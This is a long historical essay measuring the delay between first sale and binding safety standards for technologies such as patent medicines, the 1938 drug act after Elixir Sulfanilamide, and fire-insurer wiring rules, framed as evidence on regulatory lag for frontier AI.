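# How Quickly Past Technologies Moved from Unregulated Sale to Safety Standards, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

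## What counts as a safety standard and how the delay before one is measured

A safety standard is a written rule about how to build, test, label or use a product so that it does not injure people. Examples include wiring codes, drug-approval rules and crash-test requirements for cars. Few such rules existed when the products they cover first went on sale. American companies sold electric lighting, cars, X-ray machines and radium for years, and medicines for generations, before the law required these products to be safe.

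The gap between a technology's first sale and its first safety standard matters again because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies already sell these models to the public while legislatures argue over which safety standards sellers should have to meet. Past technologies offer some evidence about how long such arguments last, but the length of the gap depends on which rules count as safety standards. Governments regulated the car early if speed limits count, but the main American law on how cars are built came in 1966.

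### Kinds of rule

A voluntary standard comes from a private or professional body, such as an engineering society or trade association, and there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. A binding standard is one that the law requires sellers or users to meet. Lawyers often call these soft law and hard law. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* uses the same terms to explain to actuaries why regulation trails invention.

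Binding standards vary in how much they require of manufacturers. Labelling laws require the least, since a company may sell a dangerous product as long as the label is truthful about the danger. Rules for users, such as driving licences, regulate the customer rather than the product. Design rules apply to the manufacturer and can prescribe either a method (a given thickness of insulation) or only an outcome (the wire must carry a given current without overheating). Margan describes this as a choice between certainty and flexibility. Premarket approval is stricter still, because nobody may sell the product until a regulator has reviewed evidence of its safety. This moves the burden of proof from the official who suspects a danger to the company that wants to sell.

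Courts can also enforce safety rules without a statute, through liability, the duty to pay for injuries one has caused. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. A published voluntary standard is useful evidence of what that care involves, so a company that ignores it risks paying damages. Although negligence law exists before the product does, its protection can be delayed because the injured person has to prove the cause, find a defendant with money, and then wait for compensation. American factory workers faced all of these obstacles in the decades after the Civil War. Machinery had made their work far more dangerous, but, as Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* explains, the existing negligence law let them sue only the individual at fault. Later laws made it easier to sue the employer. Even then, an Illinois commission found,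 only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years.

Insurers can impose safety standards by contract. A fire insurance company can write rules for a building, send an inspector, and refuse the policy or raise the premium if the owner has not followed them. An owner who needs insurance to borrow money has little choice but to comply, whether or not a law requires it. Insurers set standards for electrical wiring this way, so counting only statutes would miss most of that history.

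### Five dates and two delays

Five dates are enough to describe a product's path from open sale to binding standards. The right-hand column shows them for a hypothetical home gas heater.

| Date | What it marks | Invented heater |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Customers can first buy the product, or a service that uses it | 1900 |
| First known harm | The first well-documented serious injury | 1910: a death from fumes |
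| First written standard | The first published safety standard, voluntary or binding | 1915: a trade association's guide to venting |
| First law | The first statute aimed at the product, whatever it requires | 1925: dealers must register |
| First binding safety requirement | The first legal duty on those who make, sell or professionally operate the product to meet a safety standard | 1940: every heater must have a shut-off valve |

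The delay from sale is the number of years between first sale and a given standard, and the delay from harm is the number of years between first known harm and that standard. For the heater, the trade association's guide came 15 years after the first sale and 5 years after the first death. The shut-off valve came 40 years after the first sale and 30 years after the first death. A historian of the gas trade could truthfully write that the industry responded within 5 years, while a consumer advocate could write that a valve became a legal requirement only 40 years after the first sale. These figures differ by a factor of eight because they use different starting points and different standards.

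The measured delay also depends on other choices about which dates to use. If manufacturers sold only a few hundred heaters before 1920, we could reasonably count from 1920, which halves the longest delay. Laws often take effect several years after they are passed, so the delay depends on which of those dates we use. Where a labelling law came long before a rule on the product itself, a single "binding" date leaves out most of what happened, so both intervals need to be given.

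First known harm is probably the hardest of the five dates to fix, especially when the harm is latent, appearing months or years after exposure with a cause that is hard to see. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists dated the first warnings about fourteen hazards and traced what governments and companies did next. The agency dated the first reports of radiation injury to 1896 and the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. In 2001 it still expected asbestos dust to kill many thousands of Europeans over the next fifty years, because the cancer takes so long to develop. It chose 1974 for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but acknowledged that some people would argue for an earlier date.

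A warning also does not count as a rule. In 1899 John Dennis, a New York journalist, campaigned for state licences for people who operated X-ray machines. The European Environment Agency notes that many decades passed before anyone acted on the idea. His campaign is good evidence that the danger was known, but it does not mark any of the three dates that end a delay.

### Disaster and foresight

A disaster-driven standard is adopted in response to a particular event or a visible run of injuries. An anticipatory standard is adopted before the harm it addresses has occurred on a large scale. The product can already exist, in a laboratory or on the market, as long as the rule precedes most of the injuries. An anticipatory standard therefore doesn't require a regulator to write rules for something nobody has invented yet, which Margan calls an oxymoron, perhaps fairly.

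In many cases, both foresight and disaster play a part. Reformers foresee a danger and draft a bill, which stalls in the legislature for years and then passes soon after a disaster. The disaster determines when the bill passes, though much of the text comes from the reformers' foresight. If the new rule would not have prevented the disaster that got it passed, somebody has probably used the occasion for an older purpose, good or bad. *The ‘Old AI’*, a study of early electricity regulation, describes how accidents gave an opportunity to private interests as well as to people concerned with public welfare. This was easier with electricity because it was new and mysterious, and few people understood where the danger came from.

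### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known explanation of why standards come late comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people could control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then investors have built factories, customers have formed habits, and some voters and companies have a stake in leaving things as they are.

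The two halves of the dilemma correspond roughly to two periods. Ignorance holds regulators back from first sale until first known harm, and cost and opposition hold them back from then until the first binding requirement. Ignorance would then account for 10 of the heater's 40 years, and cost and opposition for the other 30. The division is rough because one documented injury seldom settles what caused it, and when harm is latent, the argument over causes can take up much of the second period as well. Still, the European Environment Agency judged from its fourteen histories that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

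To ease the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He also thought that systems of many small units were easier to correct than systems of a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

Regulators have since done better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes the tension between knowledge and control as real and widespread but often surmountable. One reason is that a new product can do harm in a familiar way. Chemists already know what burning fuel gives off, so regulators can anticipate a new engine's emissions without waiting for casualties. Regulators have also done well with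 nuclear power and civil aviation, where operators can build precaution into the equipment and the daily routine. The harder cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. Even in the easy cases, according to the article, rules usually lag behind the product before catching up.

### Earlier attempts to measure the gap

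In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn made an early attempt to measure this kind of delay, which he called "cultural lag". In American forestry, one of his examples, he judged that the country should have adopted a conservation policy around 1875, dated its actual arrival to about 1904, and concluded that the lag was at least a quarter of a century. The weakness of this method is that the starting date depends on his judgment of when the policy should have been adopted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and that it survived partly because it made social criticism look like objective measurement. Counting from a sale or an injury avoids this problem, but the resulting number doesn't show whether the delay was too long.

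The most direct precedent is a set of notes that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen compiled in June 2013. Branwen separates "regulatory delay", the wait for officials to permit something already feasible, from "regulatory lag", the gap between feasibility and a rule that reacts to it. (In that vocabulary the delay from sale and the delay from harm both measure lag.) Software was mostly unregulated, so Branwen expected it to show lag. Finding little research that compiled such gaps, Branwen estimated a few directly:

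- Computer hacking. Enthusiasts were breaking into the telephone network by the mid-1960s, and Congress passed the first major American computer-crime laws in the mid-1980s, about two decades later.
- High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. Branwen still saw no adequate American regulation of it.
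- Driverless cars. Several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US Defense Department in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on the subject in 2011, six years later.

Branwen concluded that legislatures respond slowly, on the timescale of political cycles. A rapid advance in AI could therefore last half a decade or more without meaningful political control.

The trading case is much like that of the invented heater. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The existing mechanism for halting trading was not triggered, because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell 9.16 per cent. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading in an individual share after a sudden 10 per cent move. The rules came 12 years after the technology became feasible and 35 days after the crash. Branwen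 thought they did little, and so did not count them as the end of the lag.

The notes' general finding, that the gap lasts years, seems reliable, but the individual figures are much less so. The cases are few and reflect one person's interests, the starting events range from a prank to a prize race, and two of the three stories were unfinished in 2013. Only driverless cars threaten the kind of physical injury that a safety standard addresses, and Nevada acted at Google's urging to allow their testing, which is closer to granting permission than to imposing a restraint.

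More systematic work exists, including Coad, Biggi and Giuliani's statistical study of national bans, but there is still no agreed method. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a 2026 post, looked for a formal way to quantify regulatory lag and found none. It therefore measured the time from each of six AI milestones to the first official recognition and then to the first binding rule. The median for China is 10.2 months in one calculation and 31 months in another that groups the milestones differently. For driverless cars in the United States, the post gives 24 months, against Branwen's six years, because it counts from a later milestone. Its figures for older technologies also vary with the endpoint: aviation took 23 years to get its first federal regulation and 55 to get a dedicated safety agency, while nuclear power took 4 and 33.

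### The five cases

The main cases are patent medicines (branded remedies that anyone could buy, often with secret ingredients), electrical wiring and appliances, automobiles, X-ray machines, and radium. All five were sold before safety standards governed them, and all five injured people. Their differences help separate the causes of delay. For example, a house fire or a car crash is obvious at once, whereas radium did much of its damage years after exposure. Most of the evidence is American, with British and international events included where they came first or went differently. The dates could well have been different in a country with other courts, insurers and legislatures.

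Choosing cases this way leaves out products that received a standard before they hurt anyone, as well as products that looked dangerous but turned out to be harmless. The five cases therefore cannot show how often foresight succeeds. The European Environment Agency's case histories had the same limitation, since most were "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. In a second volume, the agency looked for the opposite error, precautionary rules that later proved unnecessary. Steamboats, aircraft, and recombinant DNA provide a partial check on the five cases. Scientists began writing rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, before it had injured anyone.

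## Patent medicines: from open sale to proof of safety in 1938

Few patent medicines had patents. The name came from the letters patent, or royal grants, that some English makers held, and it came to be used for the whole trade. An American patent would have forced the maker to publish the formula, and most makers kept theirs secret and relied on a trademarked name. English brands reached the American colonies by the early eighteenth century, and after the Civil War cheap printing and national markets turned a modest trade into an industry. In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated the country's spending on these remedies at about $75 million.

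Many patent medicines did nothing, while others contained a good deal of alcohol or opiates. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy reproduces an advertisement for a cough syrup made with morphine, chloroform and alcohol. Parents gave crying babies "soothing syrups" containing morphine, heroin or opium, and some of the babies became addicted. The National Library of Medicine's history *Pure Food and Drugs* counts this among the worst abuses of the trade. Few labels listed ingredients, so a parent could not avoid opium by reading the bottle, and a doctor treating a drowsy infant could easily miss the cause, much as happens when an injury appears long after exposure.

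Newspapers had a financial reason not to warn readers about patent medicines. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) reports that the medicines were among newspapers' most important sources of advertising revenue, and that the makers used this as leverage. Their advertising contracts commonly included a clause that cancelled the deal if the newspaper's state passed a law restricting sales of the medicines. Some contracts also lapsed if the paper printed anything hostile to the trade. In November 1905, Mark Sullivan exposed the makers' hold over the press in *Collier's*, a national magazine.

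### Twenty-seven years of failed bills

Congress received its first bill for a general food and drug law in 1879 and passed such a law in 1906. An 1848 law barred adulterated drugs from entering the country but did not cover remedies made in the United States. The states could do little on their own. Nearly all of them passed food purity laws in the 1880s and 1890s, but only half of those laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. A manufacturer in another state could also avoid them by shipping goods in an unbroken original package.

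Congress dealt with patent medicines and food in the same bills, and disputes over food caused much of the delay. Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a bill in 1890 with strong support from corn and hog farmers, who wanted action against competitors' lard that was diluted with cottonseed oil. The Senate passed a weaker version in 1892, but allies of the cottonseed producers stopped it in the House. By 1900 the makers of two rival kinds of baking powder disagreed so strongly that any wording would offend one of them. Dealers in blended whiskey fought a labelling clause because they thought it would expose trade secrets. The Proprietary Association, which represented the patent-medicine makers, objected to any definition of "drug" wide enough to include its members' products. Its legislative committee warned that such a definition "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies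 in the United States".

Congress moved quickly on a drug law that did not cover food. In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse. At about the same time, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. The Biologics Control Act became law on 1 July 1902, about eight months after the deaths. It required anyone selling vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines to hold a federal licence, and it allowed inspectors to enter factories. American firms had begun selling diphtheria antitoxin in about 1895, so regulation came roughly seven years after sales began.

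The licensing rule was much stricter than anything Congress required of patent medicines in 1906. It was easier to pass because the deaths came soon after the injections, doctors could trace them to a particular batch, and established manufacturers wanted a licence that would restore customers' confidence. Patent-medicine makers had no such motive because their customers still trusted them.

The general bill needed a campaign, which Harvey Wiley helped build. He had run the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture since 1883, and from 1887 the bureau published studies of adulterated food. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde to volunteers, whom the press called the Poison Squad and quickly made famous. The experiments convinced him that producers should have to prove a preservative safe, a principle Congress first applied to new drugs in 1938.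 He also lectured to women's clubs, and his bureau gave reformers chemical analyses of patent medicines.

Adams's series in *Collier's*, "The Great American Fraud", began in October 1905 and described the alcohol, opiates and heart depressants in popular remedies. The American Medical Association reprinted it for doctors, and women's groups then sent Congress many petitions. A scandal about meat also helped pass the bill. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and government investigators confirmed them. In June 1906 Congress passed both a meat inspection law and the Pure Food and Drugs Act.

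### Who wanted the law

Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the Act. The public-interest explanation is that Congress stepped in because buyers could not judge what was in a product and honest makers could not prove that theirs was better. The producer-rivalry explanation is that firms wanted a law that would burden cheaper competitors, with distillers of straight whiskey hoping to hurt the blenders, and doctors hoping to hurt sales of remedies that people bought instead of paying for a visit. The bureaucratic-ambition explanation is that Wiley wanted a larger bureau, journalists wanted readers, and together they alarmed a public that could not check their claims.

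Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes, one before Adams's articles and one after. On 3 March 1903 senators voted on whether to take up a bill very similar to the later Act, and on 21 February 1906 they voted on the Act itself. For each vote, Law and Libecap fitted a probit model, a regression that estimates how one characteristic of a senator or his state changes the chance of a yes vote when the others stay the same. They measured reform sentiment by the dues that each state's members paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted controls on alcoholic remedies.

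| Characteristic of the senator's state | Effect on a yes vote, 1903 | Effect on a yes vote, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| More patent-medicine production | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Makes blended whiskey | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Makes straight whiskey | More likely | More likely |
| More doctors per head | No clear effect | More likely (weak evidence) |
| More temperance dues | No clear effect | More likely |

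In 1903, the industries that expected to lose from the bill could still keep their senators' support, and reform sentiment made no measurable difference. By 1906 the pattern had reversed. Law and Libecap conclude that all three accounts are partly right. Business and reform groups both wanted something from the law, but their aims conflicted, and the press broke the stalemate by making it politically damaging to be seen defending the industries that expected to lose.

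The conclusion is plausible, but two votes are weak evidence for it. The results would also reflect anything else that changed between 1903 and 1906, including President Theodore Roosevelt's decision to press his party for the bill. The Senate passed the Act by 63 votes to 4, but Law and Libecap's data show only 71 per cent of senators voting yes. They seem to have grouped absent senators with opponents, so the 1906 estimates may reflect absence more than opposition. That would still fit their argument, since a senator who had become afraid to vote against pure food might well have stayed away.

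The way the Act was enforced counts against the idea that producers simply got the law they wanted. Wiley enforced it in ways that favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but he soon resigned, and his successors did not share his ties to those producers. Consumer groups were disappointed too. They had campaigned hardest about patent medicines, and Law and Libecap judge that the government never successfully regulated that industry under the Act.

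### What the 1906 Act required

The Act prohibited the shipment of adulterated or misbranded food and drugs across state lines. Drugs listed in the two standard reference books, the *United States Pharmacopoeia* and the *National Formulary*, had to meet the standards of strength and purity given there, unless the label stated otherwise. A secret remedy appeared in neither book, so it only had to match what its maker promised. The maker also had to state the amount of any alcohol, opium, cocaine or a few other listed substances it contained.

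The seller had almost no other duties. He did not have to list the other ingredients, test the product, show that it worked, or send the government any information before selling it. A soothing syrup full of morphine remained legal as long as the label stated how much morphine it contained. (Congress later restricted opiate sales through the Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914.) Officials had to prove that a label was false or misleading before they could remove the product.

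The Act covered labels but not advertising, so sellers could move their claims from the package to advertisements. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) gives the example of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt. Its package described it only as a natural combination of minerals, but its makers said on the radio that it cured arthritis and high blood pressure. Other manufacturers advertised that they complied with the Act, which customers could easily have mistaken for official approval.

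The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 1911, when it held in *United States v. Johnson* that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. The case concerned Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, a worthless product that officials had seized in large quantity. Congress tried to close this gap in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false therapeutic claims on labels if the seller meant to defraud the buyer. Prosecutors now had to prove that a seller knew his medicine was worthless, so sellers could escape conviction if they believed their claims or convincingly pretended to.

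The Banbar case showed how hard this standard was to meet. Meadows (2006) recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* that a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. At his trial the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for him. The weed itself was harmless, but a patient who took it in place of insulin would die, and a law about honest labels had no good way to deal with that danger.

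### The bill of 1933

Walter Campbell headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had grown out of Wiley's bureau. Early in 1933 he went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, about insecticide residues on fruit. Campbell also described what was wrong with the 1906 Act, and he left with permission to draft a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the draft on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

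The draft did not include premarket approval. David Cavers, a law professor who helped write it, says in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product was on sale and then went to court. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better if it could work, but he doubted that Congress would have accepted it or that the science was ready.

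Even this milder bill took five years to pass. The affected industries were large, and nearly every member of the House had some of their factories, shops or farms in his district. Drug sellers told people they would lose the right to treat themselves with aspirin or bicarbonate of soda. Publishers again feared losing advertising, and by Cavers's count *The New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress one message supporting the bill but never made it a priority.

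The law barred the FDA from spending money on lobbying, so its staff put together an exhibition of products that they could not remove from sale. A reporter named it the American Chamber of Horrors. *Part II* of the FDA's official history says the exhibits included a radium tonic called Radithor, an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman, and Banbar. Women's organisations campaigned for the bill through every revision. Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, attacked the bill as too weak, and Cavers thought this discouraged liberals who might have helped to stop it getting weaker.

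Three disputes used up most of the time:

- Seizures. The FDA could seize a dangerous or fraudulent product in many places at once. Drug companies wanted to limit it to a single seizure until a court had decided the case. The Senate voted for a limit of this kind in 1935, by 44 to 29, with an exception for products that posed an imminent danger to health.
- Advertising. The FDA wanted to police it, and so did the Federal Trade Commission, which already had the power and mostly used it to order advertisers to stop. The House rejected a compromise in June 1936 by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died for that session. In March 1938 Congress gave the job to the Commission in a separate law.
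- Fruit. Apple growers sprayed with lead arsenate. They wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's scientists on how much of it could remain on an apple.

None of these arguments concerned whether a company should test a new drug before selling it.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new drug that cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) gives the fullest account of what followed. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) gives the product's composition as 72 per cent diethylene glycol,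 16 per cent water and 10 per cent sulfanilamide, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel to improve the taste.

The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and smell. It did not test the mixture on animals or look up the solvent in the medical journals, which had already published evidence that it could damage the kidneys. The law required neither step. In early September the company sent 240 gallons around the country in 633 shipments.

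Many of the victims were children with sore throats. They stopped passing urine and suffered severe abdominal pain, vomiting and convulsions, and most died one to three weeks after falling ill. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York.

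When inspectors reached Bristol, they found that Massengill already knew its product could kill. The firm had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return it, but had not mentioned the danger. At the FDA's insistence, it sent a second message that said "Product may be dangerous to life." Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the remaining stock. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a description such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A salesman in Texas refused to say where his stock had gone until state officials jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina said that he had given the medicine to five people and that none had died. An inspector found one of the bottles on a lumber worker's grave, where his family had left it according to custom, and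 learned that four of the doctor's five patients had died.

The searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons. The remaining amount, a little under six gallons, caused all the deaths, and Junod cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000 people.

The 1906 Act did not prohibit the sale of a poisonous medicine, so the FDA made its 25 seizures on the ground that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. Campbell called the charge "technical and trivial". If Massengill had sold the product as a solution, the FDA could not have seized it.

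Historians disagree slightly about the number of deaths. The best figure is probably Akst's 105, made up of 71 adults and 34 children, because it comes with a breakdown and is consistent with a state-by-state list of victims. That list, by US Deadly Events in *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning*, totals 98 without the doubtful cases and 106 with them. Meadows and Junod both give 107. Cavers, writing within months of the Act, when the count was still incomplete, gave at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. More than 300 people went to hospital, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

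Samuel Massengill, who owned the company, said of the deaths, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Watkins killed himself. Massengill pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding and was fined $26,000, the largest penalty ever imposed under the 1906 Act and about $250 for each death. Time reported in 1938 that relatives of the dead had already collected more than $150,000, or roughly $1,400 a death. Liability law made the company pay, but only after its product had killed people.

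### How the stalled bill became law

Copeland responded within weeks, introducing a short separate bill in the special session of late 1937. It barred anyone from shipping a drug across state lines unless experts generally recognised it as safe or the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill. The drafters of 1933 had thought premarket control politically impossible, but it met less argument than the rules about apples, and the Senate passed Copeland's version without debate on 5 May 1938.

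The apple growers kept fighting to the end. On 1 June, the House passed the main bill with a clause that let any federal district court suspend an FDA regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture had said that he would rather keep the old law than accept the clause. House and Senate negotiators softened it, Congress held its final vote on 13 June, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Copeland had died four days after the final vote, and Cavers thought that overwork on the bill had shortened his life.

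The disaster's effect on the contents of the Act is much clearer than its effect on whether or when it passed. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call stories that credit a disaster with a whole law commonplace among scholars of regulation. Cavers, however, wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, while Junod is not sure that it could have passed without public support. On the contents, Cavers thought it quite possible that the deaths would have occurred even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill on time, because nothing in it required a test before sale. Officials would have had a better reason to seize the bottles, but people would already have been drinking from them.

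Under the new rule, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe for the use described on its label. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally sixty days, approval was automatic, so an overworked or timid agency could let a drug through by doing nothing. Remedies already on the market under the 1906 Act mostly escaped this review, but the new law dealt with some of their abuses by requiring adequate directions for safe use, authorising factory inspections, and prohibiting false therapeutic claims even where fraud could not be proved.

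In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used the safety rule to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in western Europe linked the drug to malformations in thousands of babies, a danger that Congress had not imagined in 1938. In October 1962, 24 years after requiring proof of safety, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, and ended automatic approval.

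### The five dates for patent medicines

| Date | Event in the United States | Year |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | English brands reach the colonies; a national industry grows after 1865 | Early 1700s |
| First known harm | Infants poisoned by opiate syrups, with no agreed first case | By the mid-1800s |
| First written standard | Pure Food and Drugs Act | 1906 |
| First law | Pure Food and Drugs Act | 1906 |
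| First binding safety requirement | For labels: a duty to declare opiates and other listed substances | 1906 |
| | For the product: proof that a new drug is safe | 1938 |

The 1820 *Pharmacopoeia* does not count as the first written standard here because it left out secret remedies. Measured from sale in the early 1700s, the labelling rule came after about two centuries and the requirement for proof of safety after more than 230 years. Measured from the growth of the national industry after 1865, the delays were 41 and 73 years. The delay between harm and regulation is less certain, but it was roughly half a century for labels and nearly ninety years for proof of safety. The intervals were far shorter for Elixir Sulfanilamide alone. The first shipments left in early September 1937, the first patients died later that month, and Roosevelt signed the Act nine months after that.

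## Electrical wiring and appliances: rules written by fire insurers

Electric light went on sale in the United States around 1880, and fire insurers in New York published rules for installing it in October 1881. They could move quickly because they did not have to persuade a legislature. They could decline to insure a building if its owner ignored the rules.

The early customers for electric light were mostly cities, shops and factories, which bought arc lamps. In an arc lamp, current jumps between two carbon rods and produces a glare too harsh for a living room. The Brush Electric Company installed street lights in Cleveland in 1879 and lit Broadway in 1880, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. Thomas Edison's incandescent bulb suited rooms better. His generating station on Pearl Street began supplying about 80 sites in lower Manhattan in September 1882.

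Both kinds of lighting could start a fire. Arc lamps threw off sparks and dropped pieces of burning carbon, and a wire too thin for its current could get hot enough to ignite whatever it touched. The risk of a fatal shock came mainly from the high voltages outdoors. Arc-lighting companies usually put forty lamps on one circuit. Each lamp needed 50 volts, so the circuit ran at 2,000 volts, while Edison's network never exceeded 220.

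In May 1881 Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". O'Reilly's textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, which quotes his letter, reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Earley (2021) is probably describing the same fires when he writes in *125 and Counting* that a group of mutual insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered.

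### The first rules

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* dates from 19 October 1881 and consists of five rules. Wires had to have two coats of insulation and conduct 50 per cent more than the lamps needed. Installers had to keep wires for arc lamps eight inches apart and those for incandescent lamps two and a half inches apart. Each arc lamp needed a glass globe, closed at the bottom, to catch sparks and hot carbon. Buildings that received current from outside needed a shut-off at the entrance.

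The fifth rule also contained something close to premarket approval. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply first, list the lamps, and send in three feet of the wire with an electrician's certificate stating how much current it could carry. None of the five rules mentioned electric shock.

The Edison Electric Light Co expected the rules to become national. In a January 1882 bulletin, it complained that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" and that its own system would suffer as a result until it was proven.

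British insurers and engineers followed within months. The Phoenix Fire Office, an insurance company, published wiring rules in February 1882. In May the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee of scientists and engineers, which wrote its *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks* in six weeks. The rules required a fuse, a piece of metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current grows too large. They also included a short section headed "Danger to Person". Under this section, nobody inside a building should be exposed to a shock of more than 60 volts from alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and no two points in a room should differ by more than 200 volts.

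The engineers had good rules but could not enforce them. Insurers preferred their own, and *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, published by the society's modern successor, the IET, counts at least 26 rival sets of rules in Britain by 1899. A contractor wiring a house had to satisfy both the electricity supplier and the householder's insurer. One council that supplied electricity applied the engineers' rules only where the building had no fire insurance, according to the conditions given in Chest of Books' *Undertaker's Regulations For Wiring Work*. More than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' rules by 1916, 34 years after the rules were first published.

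### Why fire insurers acted

A lighting company was paid once its system was working, but the insurer had to cover the loss if the building later burned down, and it may well have set the premium before the owner considered electric light. Because the insurer received a claim for every fire, it could compare losses across dozens of buildings and notice a pattern that a single mill owner would have missed.

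An insurer could also act before a fire. The New York rules required owners to place wires where the board's surveyors could easily inspect them. Owners had a reason to demand safe wiring from their contractors, because an insurer could refuse a policy or raise the premium without anyone having to prove in court that a particular wire was dangerous.

Working through a board probably mattered too. A single insurer with strict rules would have lost customers to laxer competitors, but when the local insurers shared one set of rules, property owners had fewer alternatives.

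The same interest limited how strict the rules could be. Insurers wanted people to build and insure wired buildings. Earley quotes a speaker at an 1896 conference on wiring rules who warned that if high standards made installation too expensive, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". The speaker thought overcautious British officials had already held back the business in London. Fire insurers also paid for burned property, not for people killed by a shock.

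### The New York wire deaths of 1889

City and state governments mostly regulated overhead street wires. In 1884 the New York legislature ordered the state's largest cities to put all telegraph, telephone and electric-light wires underground by 1 November 1885. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), Judge Van Brunt wrote that compliance had proved impossible. New laws in 1885 and 1887 set up a board to plan underground conduits, approve repairs and order wires down, but the board had not provided enough conduits by 1889. A blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles all over New York City. According to the City University of New York, the Brush company then threatened to leave if it had to bury its wires.

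On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed a lineman. Three days later another lineman died while working above a street near New York's City Hall, and his burning body hung in the wires for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered every badly insulated electric-light wire removed and had the arc lights switched off, which left streets dark.

The lighting companies won an injunction, saying that the city was cutting down sound wires along with bad ones and that its own board had stopped them from making repairs. Van Brunt's court rejected the excuse about repairs because the companies could have gone to court for any permits the board had unjustly refused, and they had not tried. It also rejected their demand for advance notice, holding that a wire that could kill a passer-by was a public nuisance that officials could remove at once. A newspaper report of February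 1890, preserved by Papers Past, describes miles of wire cut down, streets in near darkness, and the Brush company discharging all of its roughly 500 men.

The deaths led the city to enforce a policy that the legislature had adopted five years earlier. The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster, by contrast, changed the law.

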